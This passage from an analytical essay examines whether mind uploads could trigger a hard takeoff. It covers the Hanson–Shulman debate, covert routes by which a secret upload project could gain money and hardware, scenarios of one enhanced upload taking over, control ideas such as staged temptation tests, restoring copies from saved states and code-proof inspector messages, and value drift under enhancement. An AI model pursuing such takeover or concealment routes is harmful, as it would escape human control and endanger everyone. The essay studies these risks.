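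If everyone uploaded and none of the uploads were conscious, human experience would end. Most people would consider that a catastrophe, though someone who thinks that only suffering matters might not mind, since a world without experience contains no pain. If the volunteers knew that uploads might not be conscious, each could still give valid consent, just as a mountaineer can accept a risk of death. But none of them could accept the end of all human experience on anyone else's behalf. That outcome would not be any individual volunteer's choice, because it would happen only if nobody stayed behind.

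Voluntary uploading would end the biological human species only if almost everyone agreed to it. If 1 percent of 8 billion people refused, the 80 million who remained would easily be enough to continue the species. People disagree about almost everything, and about a quarter of Thornton's participants wanted neither immortality nor a longer life. If everyone did sign up, it would be reasonable to suspect that poverty or a very persuasive AI had influenced them.

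A government could try to prevent consensual extinction by forbidding the last few million people to upload. But that would force them to grow old and die in their bodies for the sake of humanity, which is hard to defend to someone who is already dying. It would be better to make biological life good enough that some people want to keep it. A government could also delay uploading until scientists understand consciousness better. According to Scientific American, there is a case for holding back the research that leads to uploading, but the same work in neuroscience and imaging also improves medicine, and its near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks.

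## How an uploaded mind could start a hard takeoff

In a hard takeoff, nobody would have time to watch an enhanced upload and stop it if it turned out badly, as people could if enhancement were slow. Uploads might reach superhuman ability by running faster, copying themselves, training copies and selecting the best, editing the brain model, or designing a new AI. The first routes on this list need almost no understanding of the brain, and they supply the labour for the later ones.

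### Running faster and making copies

To speed up an upload, engineers need faster computers or more of them working in parallel. They need to know how to divide the model among processors, but not how the brain thinks. Sandberg (2014) notes in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that the speedup is limited because a brain can only be split into so many parts that run at once.

An upload that runs faster has the same ideas sooner, but it isn't more intelligent, and some ideas may be beyond it however long it thinks. Copying multiplies the work uploads can do, but doesn't make any one of them more intelligent.

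Suppose a project runs 1,000 copies of a researcher at 100 times human speed. In a calendar year, each copy lives through 100 years, so together they do 100,000 person-years of thinking. But no single line of thought gets more than 100 years. If a theory takes 300 years of thinking, with each step depending on the one before, the project needs three calendar years to work it out, however many copies it runs.

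Running an upload twice as fast takes roughly twice the computing power, so the same hardware could run 100,000 copies at human speed or, if the brain model could be divided finely enough, 10 copies at 10,000 times human speed. Both would produce 100,000 person-years of thought in a calendar year, but the longest line of thought would be one year in the first case and 10,000 years in the second.

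The outside world would not speed up, so to an upload running at 100 times human speed, a week-long experiment would feel like almost two years. Hanson points out in Extropy that ordinary computers would seem slower too. Fast uploads would therefore make the most progress in mathematics and some kinds of programming, and the least in work that involves growing cells or building factories.

Hanson mentions two other limits. A large family of copies would think alike, which is a disadvantage in creative work because all 1,000 researchers might overlook the same thing. Uploads might also go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. At 100 times human speed, an upload would accumulate 300 years of experience in three calendar years. The project could restart it from an earlier backup, but it would then know about the work done since that backup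 only from what its predecessor had written down.

### Training and selecting the best copies

A project only has to train an upload once. One copy can spend ten years learning neuroscience, and the project can then copy it to get a thousand neuroscientists. The project could also teach each of a hundred copies differently and keep the one that learned the most. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon suggests saving an upload at a moment of peak productivity and restarting it from that state whenever its performance drops.

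None of this requires understanding the brain, just as a teacher can recognise a good student without knowing what makes the student good. The copies are still limited to what the original brain could have become, so even the best copy of a physicist would be no more capable than a human physicist could be. But an organisation of a million such copies, all rested and trained for the job, might do things that no human organisation could.

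### Improving a brain by trial and error

To go beyond the original brain, somebody has to change the model. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that nobody can safely alter one part without affecting others. But evolution improved brains without understanding them, and she argues that people could try variations too. The method would work like this:

1. Vary the model: make many copies of an upload, each with a small random change, such as stronger connections in one region.
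2. Test the copies on tasks that require the ability the project wants.
3. Keep the copies that do best.
4. Repeat, using those copies as the new starting point.

Most random changes to a brain would harm it, but the method needs only a few that help. Suppose a round of changes lowers scores on some test by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies will typically score about 5.5 points above the original, and the best of 10,000 about 6.7 points above it. Ten times as much hardware adds only about 1.2 points to each round, so large gains have to come from many rounds.

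Brains may be so fragile that almost every change makes them slightly worse. But some children who have had half of their brain removed grow up to walk and talk, so brains can tolerate at least some large changes. Nobody knows how often a random change would improve a healthy brain.

Each round also takes time, because the only known way to find out how well a mind thinks is to let it think. To get better researchers, the project might have to give each copy a research problem and a year to work on it. The copies can take the test at the same time, but each still has to live through the full year. Fifty rounds would then take 50 subjective years, or six calendar months at 100 times human speed.

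An hour-long puzzle test would cut the fifty rounds to half an hour of calendar time. But it would select copies that are good at hour-long puzzles, and it would miss a copy that solves them brilliantly and has a breakdown three months later. It would also be a poor check on whether the copies still cared about the same things as the original. (The failed copies would be minds too, and some of them might suffer.)

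The project could use this method for only a few rounds, until the copies were somewhat smarter than any human, and then ask them to find a better way to reach superintelligence.

### Deliberate editing and new AI

Deliberate editing means changing a brain model because you know what the change will do. It requires understanding how the brain produces thought, which the people who made the upload may not have figured out. But an upload would be much easier to study than a living brain, because scientists could record every simulated cell, change one thing, and rerun the same moment to see the effect.

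Hanson expected engineers to make emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper by taking shortcuts in the software. In an exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could save so much without understanding how the emulation worked. He added that anyone who could make an upload a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also make it more intelligent. Hanson replied that the savings would be possible because the first emulation would probably be far more detailed than necessary. This weakens the objection, because removing unnecessary detail takes much less insight than improving what remains.

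Uploads could also design a new AI instead of modifying their own brains. They would need to understand intelligence, though not necessarily the brain. Salamon argues that if human researchers can design such an AI, simulated researchers can do it faster. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine studying the relevant work for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that run a thousand times faster than a human, and asked whether he would still be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month. Hanson's experience in AI had led him to expect the remaining problems to be very hard. They may be, since some may need a long series of dependent steps, but Shulman's thought experiment shows that the number of working years humans would need is a poor guide to how long uploads would take.

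### Hanson and Shulman on the first project's lead

A fast takeoff would be less dangerous if many rival groups went through it at the same time. In November 2008, Hanson and Shulman debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether the first successful project would gain a decisive lead.

Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" describes a race between investors. Once a project with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try, and most fail within a decade. Eventually one produces a sane, cooperative emulation. Investment then surges. Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubts the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader makes its emulation cheaper, mostly through many small improvements, and starts selling copies once they cost much less than a human wage. Customers and regulators take months or years to adjust.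 The leader's country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson doesn't think the project could take over the world without a powerful cartel or a strong world government.

Hanson's main reason is that information leaks. Humans gained an enormous lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy their inventions, while early farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy theirs. Hanson also cites Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals, but within a few years it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concludes that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as on a few key insights.

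Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, argues that a project with cheap uploads can create that community itself. Uploads would do the engineering work that Engelbart's tools helped people do. Once running an upload costs less than hiring an engineer, the project can copy its best staff as many times as its hardware allows.

He gives a simple model of what happens next. Let s be the project's knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving emulations. Let h be its hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The project gains knowledge at the rate

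ds/dt = h × e(s)

As the project learns more, it runs emulations more efficiently, so the same hardware supports more researchers, who learn faster. The speed of this growth depends on how much each gain in knowledge improves efficiency. Suppose the project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for a million emulated researchers. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, the workforce grows a thousandfold in about 25 days. If the project has to quadruple its knowledge to double its efficiency, the same growth takes about 20 years, although the workforce still grows about fiftyfold in the first year. In both cases, ten times the hardware makes the growth ten times as fast.

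Nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth, and efficiency cannot rise forever on either. The model also treats a million researchers working for one minute as equal to one researcher working for almost two years. Some research steps must happen in order, so the 25-day figure is too optimistic. Still, improving software involves less waiting for the outside world than most research does, which favours Shulman's argument.

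The project would need the hardware. Shulman expects that a government that discovered the project would seize the technology and give the project a large share of the country's server farms. A project that stayed secret could have its uploads write music, books and computer games, and sell them online without revealing who made them. It could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, and prove it had the technology by immediately producing complex, original text on any subject.

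Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion. He argued that the project's profits would make it rich, but other rich firms could invest in research too. A project that used its own uploads as researchers would also give up the rent they could have earned elsewhere, so their labour would not really be cheap. James Miller, an economist who joined the debate, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed.

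Hanson is right about rent in a market that already accepts uploads, but in his own scenario buyers and regulators take months or years to get used to them. Until then, the project would lose little by keeping its uploads on research, and would also protect its secret. Shulman also doubted that money would let rivals catch up. Without the design for cheap uploads, they would get far less research for each dollar, and lenders would worry that they might not be able to enforce debts in a world that uploads were about to transform.

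Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether the copies would stay united. Shulman imagined a government scanning only loyal experts, testing their copies exhaustively, and regularly restoring them from saved states. Hanson objected that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He expected companies to choose people for their sanity and earning power, not for unusual loyalty. Shulman's paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes evolutionary pressures that would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson's doubts are more convincing for a company that sells uploads to thousands of customers than for a military project that keeps them inside its own facility.

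### The last missing component

Which of Hanson's and Shulman's predictions is more plausible depends heavily on whether scanning, cell models or computing power comes last. Their 2008 posts did not compare these three cases.

Sandberg built a statistical model of the order in which the required technologies would arrive and ran it 100,000 times. Computing power came last in 56 percent of the runs, neuroscience (which includes the cell models) in 35 percent, and scanning in 8 percent. These figures depend heavily on his own guesses. When he used an older dataset for computing power, it came last in only 32 percent of the runs and neuroscience in 51 percent.

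If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the world gets plenty of warning. Researchers emulate small animals first, and everyone can see that human brains will follow when computers are good enough. The first human upload is expensive and probably slow. In Miller's post "Billion Dollar Bots", it runs on hardware worth billions of dollars and perhaps needs ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one. A project that can barely afford one slow upload can't use a million of them to pull ahead, and rivals have years to develop their own. This is close to Hanson's market, but it might not be peaceful, because Miller expects governments to spend trillions on the race and take risks with safety once they see that human uploads are coming.

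If the cell models come last, there may be very little warning. Scanners and computers would be ready, but the simulated brains wouldn't work, and Sandberg suggests that people may have stopped paying attention because the field had seemed stuck for years. Once someone found the rule missing from the models, the leader might expand before its rivals worked out the rule themselves, because hardware that could run millions of uploads would already exist. This is much closer to Shulman's scenario, although the rule might also leak, since it could be short enough to fit in an email.

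If scanning is the last technology that uploading needs, computers may be cheap and plentiful by the time it arrives. Sandberg notes that a few brains might then serve as templates for a great many emulations. If scanning machines were rare and expensive, their owners would choose whose minds to copy.

Cheap spare hardware makes the jump more sudden because it removes the wait between the first upload and the millionth. Suppose the first upload costs a billion dollars a year to run, and the price of computing halves every two years. The cost would take 40 years to fall to about $1,000 a year, which gives people time to change their laws and rivals time to catch up. If the cell models arrive 40 years later, the first upload costs about $1,000 a year from the start.

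Spare hardware also strengthens the feedback in Shulman's model. A project with 5,000 human researchers and enough hardware for 50 uploads gains only 50 more workers when it doubles its efficiency, an increase of about 1 percent. With enough hardware for a million uploads, the same improvement adds another million. A lead is worth more when uploads run fast. Salamon notes that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. At a thousand times human speed, uploads could do 4,000 years of thinking in that time.

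Partly finished emulations would do little to make the transition more gradual. *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post on Hanson's blog, calls emulation an all-or-nothing technology and predicts that emulations would quickly displace almost all human workers. A nearly accurate model of a lawyer's brain might be insane, and nobody would hire it.

Several recent assessments suggest that computing power will not be the last requirement for emulation to be met. *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes running an emulation as the most straightforward step, though possibly still a challenge. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says that emulation requires scanning and "functionalization", or turning a scan into a working model. Salamon also thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. If these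 views are right, a lot of hardware could already be available to run the first uploads when they arrive.

Hanson warned in *Extropy* that computers would keep improving if uploading were delayed, which would give the first uploads a bigger advantage and make the transition more sudden. Eckersley and Sandberg, in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), likewise conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while computers are slower. A government that delayed uploading for safety until scientists understood consciousness would therefore make a hard takeoff more likely, unless it also slowed the growth of computing power.

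## The case for letting uploads enhance themselves

Many people who fear a hard takeoff have hoped that uploads would arrive before superhuman AI. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would allow a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the whole range of human mental work. But the poll did not cover whether uploads should enhance themselves.

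Supporters of "uploads first" may mean either of two plans. In an upload-led takeoff, uploads raise their own intelligence far beyond any human's. In the research plan, uploads stay close to human, use their speed and numbers to gain time, and work out how to design a safe successor before anyone is enhanced. Many supporters defend only the research plan, though both plans rest on the same idea about values.

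### Starting with human values

Salamon's case starts with what intelligent beings do when they have goals. Our ancestors chipped stone tools and we make laptops, and a smarter mind could change the world more deeply still. She thinks most changes on that scale would kill us. An argument for giving such power to an upload goes as follows:

1. A mind far more capable than people would remake the world to suit its aims.
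2. Most possible aims, pursued that far, leave no room for people.
3. Nobody knows how to give an AI the right aims.
4. An upload has human aims from the start.
5. So a superhuman mind that began as an upload is less likely to destroy us.

The fourth step doesn't require a theory of ethics. A scan that captured a woman's memories would also capture her love for her children, even if nobody could say where in the brain it was. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that it may be impossible to build a mind that perfectly shares a person's values unless it is an emulation of that person. On this view, an AI that learned someone's values by watching them would have to model them in more and more detail, until it was running an emulation of them.

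The same author doesn't believe in "human values", only in the values of particular people, which makes the fourth step less reassuring. In the post's example, an upload gains control of everything and carefully protects the person it was copied from. This is good for that person but not necessarily for the other eight billion people. A commenter points out that some people would build a hell for others if they could, so a perfect copy of one of them would be extremely dangerous. In her talk, Salamon uses a picture of marching soldiers to make a similar point.

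The contrast with AI is also less sharp than it was in 2010. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can describe in detail what people care about, although they may not act on it. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about a plan to produce human uploads before 2040, the organiser says only that we might plausibly expect an upload to come with a better guarantee of good aims than a language model.

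A poor scan could lose the person's values. Some supporters reply that an emulation that works at all should also be fairly close to the person in its motives, whereas AI developers can neglect safety and still have a product that works. This is plausible for large errors, which would probably leave the upload unable to function, but smaller ones might change its character and leave its abilities intact. In the early stages of one form of frontotemporal dementia, for example, people often keep their memory while losing concern for others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How safe are uploads* observes that a tumour can make a trustworthy person dangerous, and that uploading is a bigger change than a tumour.

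### People whose characters are known

Psychologists have studied people for more than a century, and the friends and colleagues of a candidate for uploading can say how she treats others. Salamon argues that a project could use this knowledge, before the first upload exists, to decide whom to scan and to design institutions that give uploads an incentive to behave well. Nobody can prepare as thoroughly for an AI whose design is still unknown.

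A commenter on *How safe are uploads* proposed cloning Yudkowsky a hundred times and raising the clones to work on friendly AI. Another replied that only the Yudkowsky who had lived his particular life had shown himself to be friendly, and that clones with different upbringings might not be. An upload would avoid this problem because it copies the adult as well as the genes.

A project could also test uploads in ways that are impossible with job applicants. Shulman suggests putting copies in staged situations while observing their software directly. Testers could let a copy believe it could steal money unseen, then restart it from the same saved state and vary the temptation. Since copies made from that state all begin with the same motives, the results would be evidence about all of them.

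However, this would be evidence about how someone behaves with roughly human abilities. An accountant who has been honest for thirty years has worked among auditors and police who could catch her. Testers could make a copy of her believe that it ruled the world, but to find out what she would do with a far more powerful mind, they would have to give her one. Her record is a good reason to trust her with research, but a much weaker one to trust whatever she might become after enhancement.

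### A thousand uploads

In 2010, a LessWrong writer arguing for uploads compared two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe is friendly, give it a psychiatric evaluation, and connect it to the internet. In the other, they upload a thousand of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople. The writer thought the second world could survive more kinds of failure, because if some of the uploads turned out to be sociopaths, the others could stop them. The writer also thought ordinary people would understand the danger, since everyone can imagine a sociopath with too much power.

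A large group is safer only if its members stay roughly equal. Suppose one in a thousand of the people who pass the project's screening is dangerous. The chance that a group of a thousand includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the uploads stay equal, this hardly matters, because the dangerous one would face hundreds of others. But if any upload could enhance itself in secret and leave the rest behind, one dangerous upload would be enough, and every extra person would add to the risk. The comparison therefore supports the research plan much better than a takeoff, unless all the uploads were enhanced together.

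This writer wanted uploads to lead the takeoff, partly for a reason that has little to do with safety. The writer thought that even a friendly AI that ruled well would leave people dependent on it, and wanted humans to improve themselves and have room to make their own mistakes. Chalmers expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains, perhaps by uploading and then enhancing the result. These are reasons to want enhancement, but they don't show that it would go well. A commenter replied to the writer that preserving human relevance was not why AI safety researchers wished for uploads. The commenter said that competent designers could build an AI that left people in charge of their own lives, but the researchers feared that someone less competent would build an AI first.

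### A brain that is hard to rewrite

An AI that understood its own program might rewrite it quickly, but an upload would find this much harder because the brain is what Salamon calls "spaghetti code". Supporters count this as an advantage. The 2010 writer expected enhanced humans to take off more slowly than a purpose-built AI, which would give others a better chance to stop them.

One commenter on *How safe are uploads* wrote that an uploaded human would not start runaway improvement on its own. Another objected that uploads could copy and modify themselves. The first replied that somebody would have to give them those powers, because an upload doesn't have a terminal just because it runs on a computer. A careful project could keep its uploads away from their own files, but whoever owns the computer does have a terminal and could begin improving the uploads by trial and error.

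A barrier to rewriting uploaded minds delays a takeoff without making it safe. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to check what each change has done. The brain's tangled structure makes that difficult too, because people who don't understand the brain well enough to plan an improvement can't inspect one either. The delay might also be short in calendar time, because uploads could run so fast.

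Another LessWrong writer suggested that a project improving uploads by repeated selection could leave a long time between rounds, so that the improved copies could look for ways to preserve their values before the next one. The project could also stop early and ask the copies to design a friendly AI instead. Everyone able to modify uploads would have to be equally patient, because a project that spent a month on each round would soon overtake one that spent ten years. The writer therefore thought it safer for a monopoly or a strict regulator to control the technology.

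### If enhancement partly fails

An AI with the wrong aims might kill everyone, but an enhanced upload whose values had changed somewhat might still care about some of what people care about. It might, for example, keep people alive but give them little freedom, or look after its own country and neglect the rest. Supporters therefore expect an upload-led takeoff to have more possible outcomes between the best case and extinction than an AI-led one.

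Suppose the best future is worth 100 points and extinction 0. An AI built from scratch has a 30 percent chance of producing the best future and otherwise kills everyone, so its expected value is 30. An enhanced upload has a 20 percent chance of producing the best future, a 50 percent chance of producing a mediocre one worth 40, and a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, so its expected value is 20 + 20 = 40. The upload is the better choice, even though it is less likely to produce the best future.

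But human minds can also be spiteful. A cruel person might keep us alive to suffer, whereas an AI that wanted our atoms for something else would have no reason to. If 5 of the 30 percentage points assigned to extinction went instead to a tyranny worth −200, the upload's expected value would fall to 30, the same as the AI's. These numbers are invented, but a small chance of something worse than extinction can cancel the benefit of many partial successes. Anyone persuaded by this argument should therefore care more about keeping cruel people out of the project than about finding the most brilliant ones.

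### Uploads as researchers

*How safe are uploads* defends the research plan. It asks why anyone should give money to the Singularity Institute, which worked on friendly AI, instead of funding brain emulation. It argues that if human society has some hope of designing a friendly AI, a community of uploads has at least as good a chance. People who care about the problem could be scanned, and their uploads would care about it too. If uploads came to do much more thinking than biological humans, they would also be more likely to finish the design before something else killed everyone. The paper doesn't propose that uploads enhance themselves, and it names unsafe self-modification as the main danger.

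The post gives two reasons to think uploads would be safe, though a commenter noticed that it promises three. The first is that the people in charge could choose whom to upload. The second is that computers would never seem faster from an upload's point of view. If computers become a thousand times faster over twenty years, a human programmer gets a thousand times more computation for each hour of thought, and might stumble on a dangerous AI by running a crude program on a huge machine. An upload that also runs a thousand times faster gets the same computation per hour of thought as before.

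In her talk, Salamon connects this to Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", according to which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The minimum would stop dropping for uploads that sped up along with their computers. She also expects that having more thought per unit of computing power would favour designs that people understand over designs that merely work. But if uploads run at human speed, or if a rival spends the extra computing power on crude experiments, the danger grows as before.

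Salamon expects a world of uploads to lead quickly to AGI. She thinks emulation would probably improve the odds of that transition going well, but she is less sure that anyone could or should make emulation arrive before AGI. The leading country could spend its head start on safety work, and fast uploads could watch a less humanlike AI more closely than biological people could. Uploads might also give more weight to the long term, since they could live indefinitely and would already have seen one radical change.

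Gaining time also means restraining everyone else. Shulman describes how two countries that distrust each other could enforce a treaty on dangerous technology. Each would contribute copies of uploads it trusted to joint inspection teams. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, to prevent them from using codes, and would regularly be restored from saved states so that they couldn't carry secrets home. He warns that the same methods could maintain a permanent tyranny. He also worries that competition could force uploads to adopt enhancements that make them more productive but risk insanity or altered values. He advises selecting, testing and cultivating the first uploads carefully.

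*First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes a guard, perhaps made from imperfect uploads, enhanced humans and limited AI programs, to protect the world from dangerous AI. It argues that the guard should not be superintelligent, "or all the same control problems will appear". The organiser of the davidad dialogue likewise presents uploading as a way to run safety researchers faster, not to make each of them more capable. None of these proposals supports letting an upload become superintelligent before anyone knows how to do so safely.

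### Whether more time would be enough

The research plan depends on people of roughly human ability being able to solve the problem given enough time. A commenter on the davidad dialogue doubts this, and guesses that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would choose a plausible-sounding but wrong solution and kill everyone. The commenter sees more hope in upgrading the uploads, which they expect to be possible but not easy. Another participant thinks a hundred years would probably be enough if the problem can be solved at all, and someone else asks why the researchers would have to build anything when their time was up.

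There are reasons to share the pessimism. No experiment on a weak AI could fully show what a superhuman one would do. Unsafe AI may also be easier to build than safe AI, so faster researchers could bring disaster sooner unless somebody controlled what they worked on. A commenter on *How safe are uploads* doubts that governments would exercise that control during an arms race. Scientific American notes that fast uploads might solve problems such as climate change and nuclear weapons before these became uncontrollable, but could also create new risks.

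There might not be many researchers, either. One commenter on the dialogue put the world's total computing power at about 10²² operations per second. That could run fewer than 10,000 uploads if a fairly simple model of each neuron were enough, and at most one if much more electrical detail were needed. Even with the simpler model, it could run fewer than ten uploads at a thousand times human speed. Better computers would raise these numbers, but until then the research plan would gain much less time than its supporters hope.

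If the pessimists are right, enhancement may look like the only way forward, but a commenter on *How safe are uploads* argues that turning a human into a full superintelligence is as hard as building one from scratch and also requires understanding the brain. Small improvements might be easier to check than a complete AI design, because testers could compare each copy with the one before. Unenhanced people would still have to judge the first changes, though, and anyone who expects them to be fooled by a plausible design for a safe AI should worry about the same mistake with a plausible change to a brain.

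## The case against trusting uploads with enhancement

Opponents of an upload-led takeoff can accept that an upload would start with human values. But they doubt that those values are safe in a mind nobody can overrule, and they expect power and enhancement to change them. They also worry that a project might scan the wrong people or copy them badly.

### One upload's preferences

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes how a single upload might take over. Engineers enhance it until it can design its own improvements, and each version is better than the last at designing the next. If this happens suddenly, one upload becomes superhuman while everyone else stays at roughly human level. It could then invent technologies nobody else could match, and stop anyone else from uploading.

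An upload that used enhancement to take control could cause a disaster without killing anyone. Bostrom calls such an outcome a "shriek", meaning that some form of posthuman life begins but covers only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. The world might permanently reflect the preferences of one egoistic upload, which at worst would be "worse than worthless".

One reply is that even a selfish upload could treat everyone else well while giving up very little. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. If an upload controlled all of that energy and gave away one billionth, other people would have about 20,000 times as much as they use today. Someone who gives a few coins to charity gives away a larger share of their wealth. An upload would therefore leave other people poor only if it were completely indifferent or hostile to them.

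Plenty of harmful rulers have wanted obedience more than wealth. An upload that wanted everybody to share its religion would not be satisfied with owning most of the Sun. Comfortable people with no say in their future could still lose most of what they might have become, which would make that future a "shriek". The reply that an upload could own most of the Sun and still leave everyone else comfortable should reassure someone who mainly fears extinction and misery, but it does little for someone who cares about who makes the decisions.

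Selfishness is also a problem for AI. Bostrom describes a small group who control the first superintelligence and choose its goals, so that the future reflects their peculiar values. But an AI's builders could at least try to give it aims that favour nobody, whereas an upload already has one person's friends, grudges and ambitions.

### What power does to people

An upload that starts out unselfish might not stay that way. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early design for an AI with good aims, argues that humans have an evolved tendency to abuse power. People are also good at rationalising, so someone who abuses power can sincerely believe that she is helping. However, he bases his case on evolutionary reasoning and offers no experiments to support it.

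In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published two studies in which leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could earn more by making choices that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first study, of 478 people, leaders with more followers or more freedom to choose did this more. The second study followed leaders over time and included 240 people. Those who scored higher for honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This weakens the case for solving the problem by scanning honest people.

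Other well-known findings are less reliable. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had just recalled having power over someone were nearly three times as likely to draw an E on their forehead that looked backwards to others. Researchers later repeated this at about twenty universities and did not find the effect. In Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards soon began to mistreat students playing prisoners, but records that came to light later show the staff had coached the guards.

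Some evidence also suggests that power strengthens traits people already have. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that feeling powerful made people take more from a shared pool if being moral mattered little to their sense of identity, and less if it mattered a lot. A project might therefore do better to look for a strong moral identity than for a high honesty score. But these experiments involved small sums of money, so the results may not apply to someone who could take over a country.

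History provides cases with higher stakes. Maximilien Robespierre argued for abolishing the death penalty in 1791. Two years later he joined the committee that governed France during the Terror, when revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death. George Washington, by contrast, gave up command of a victorious army in 1783 and left the presidency voluntarily in 1797. Historians can't separate the effect of power on Robespierre from the effects of foreign invasion and civil war. Rulers are also an unusual group, since most of them wanted to rule.

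The best reply to the historical evidence is that an upload far ahead of everyone else would have less reason to be cruel than a dictator. Dictators have rivals to frighten and soldiers to pay, and much of their cruelty helps them stay in power, whereas the upload would have no possible rivals. But it would also have less reason to be kind, because a dictator who goes too far may lose the army. A dictator's death can also bring relief, as when Stalin's successors ordered the release of about a million prisoners within a month of his death in 1953, but an upload need not age.

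A project could also undo the effects of power on an upload by restoring it to a state saved before it gained that power. This would work well for an upload that managed a laboratory, but nobody could do it to a superhuman upload that refused.

A candidate's promise that power would not change her does not settle whether she can be trusted, because she can sincerely believe it and be wrong. Bostrom cites a survey showing similar overconfidence, in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field.

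### A slightly wrong copy

Even if the project found someone whom power would not corrupt, it would have to copy the traits that made her trustworthy. Bostrom says that a successful uploading process would preserve a person's values along with her memories and skills. But it would be much easier to confirm that an upload still knew physics than to confirm that it was still as kind.

Suppose 5 percent of working uploads have a damaged character, and the project's tests catch four out of five of them. About 1 percent of the uploads that pass would still be damaged. An employer could accept that risk when hiring one person. But if the project makes a million copies of one upload that passed, there is about a 1 percent chance that all of them have the same flaw, and enhancement would make each of them better at acting on it.

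A faithful model of the brain might not be enough either. The original woman may have been patient partly because she slept well, had old friends, and lived in a body with normal hormone levels. Her upload's body would be a program that somebody wrote, and one wrong setting could leave the upload anxious for what feels like years. If the upload ran a thousand times faster than a human, an hour's phone call with her sister would feel like about six weeks. The project could run several uploads at the same speed to keep each other company, and people lived in small bands for most of our history, but this would not replace her relationship with her sister.

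Careful preparation could catch many of these problems. Before the scan, the candidate could spend months answering moral dilemmas, playing games for money and talking to interviewers. Testers could then give her upload the same tasks and compare the results. If they found a mistake in the model, they could use the recorded scan data to correct it and start over. They could not recover anything the scan had missed, because the brain would have been destroyed.

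### Values that change with each improvement

Keeping an upload faithful to the original mind gets harder once enhancement begins, because engineers are then changing the mind on purpose. To raise its intelligence without altering its values, they would need to know how the brain produces both. Critics argue that without this knowledge, engineers have to choose between barely improving the upload and letting its values drift. The upload may eventually become intelligent enough to protect its values, but they may have changed by then.

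Medicine provides a small example of how a treatment meant for one purpose can also change what people want. Some drugs prescribed to help Parkinson's patients move imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses both to control movement and to learn from rewards. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied more than 3,000 patients and reported in 2010 that about 17 percent of those taking these drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with about 7 percent of those not taking them.

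These urges often fade when a doctor lowers the dose, and restoring an upload from a backup would be even easier. But somebody has to notice the change first, and an upload that has become slightly less concerned about strangers might not worry anyone the way a patient who gambles away his savings worries his family.

Small losses add up over many changes. If each change preserves a fraction r of what matters in the upload's values, then after n changes the fraction left is

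V = rⁿ

| Preserved by each change | After 10 changes | After 50 changes | After 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Even if each change preserved 99 percent of what a project wanted to protect, almost two-thirds of it would be lost after a hundred changes. To keep 90 percent, the project would have to limit the loss from each change to about a tenth of a percent, which may be too small for any test to detect.

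The model assumes that losses compound and that nobody repairs them. It also assumes that values shrink smoothly, which may be too optimistic, because an upload could keep 99 percent of what it cared about, lose only its respect for other people's refusals, and still be very dangerous.

The upload might never repair the damage, even as it got smarter, because a mind that has stopped caring about something has no reason to want to care about it again. The mind that approves each new change is also the one that the last change produced. *Technology will destroy human nature* gives the example of someone who is having a bad day and changes their brain to feel a little better all the time. Permanent bliss, which used to seem unappealing, now seems less bad, so they change their brain a little more.

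Defenders reply that a smarter upload may learn to stop the drift early. If each change preserved 99 percent of its values and it learned to stop the drift after ten changes, it would keep about 90 percent. If it improved gradually, so that the first change lost 1 percent and each later change lost half as much as the one before, it would keep about 98 percent however many changes it made. It would also have a motive to prevent drift. Yudkowsky points out that Gandhi could have chosen to become evil but didn't want to, because he cared about the people who would have been hurt. An upload that cared about people would similarly refuse any change that it knew would make it cruel.

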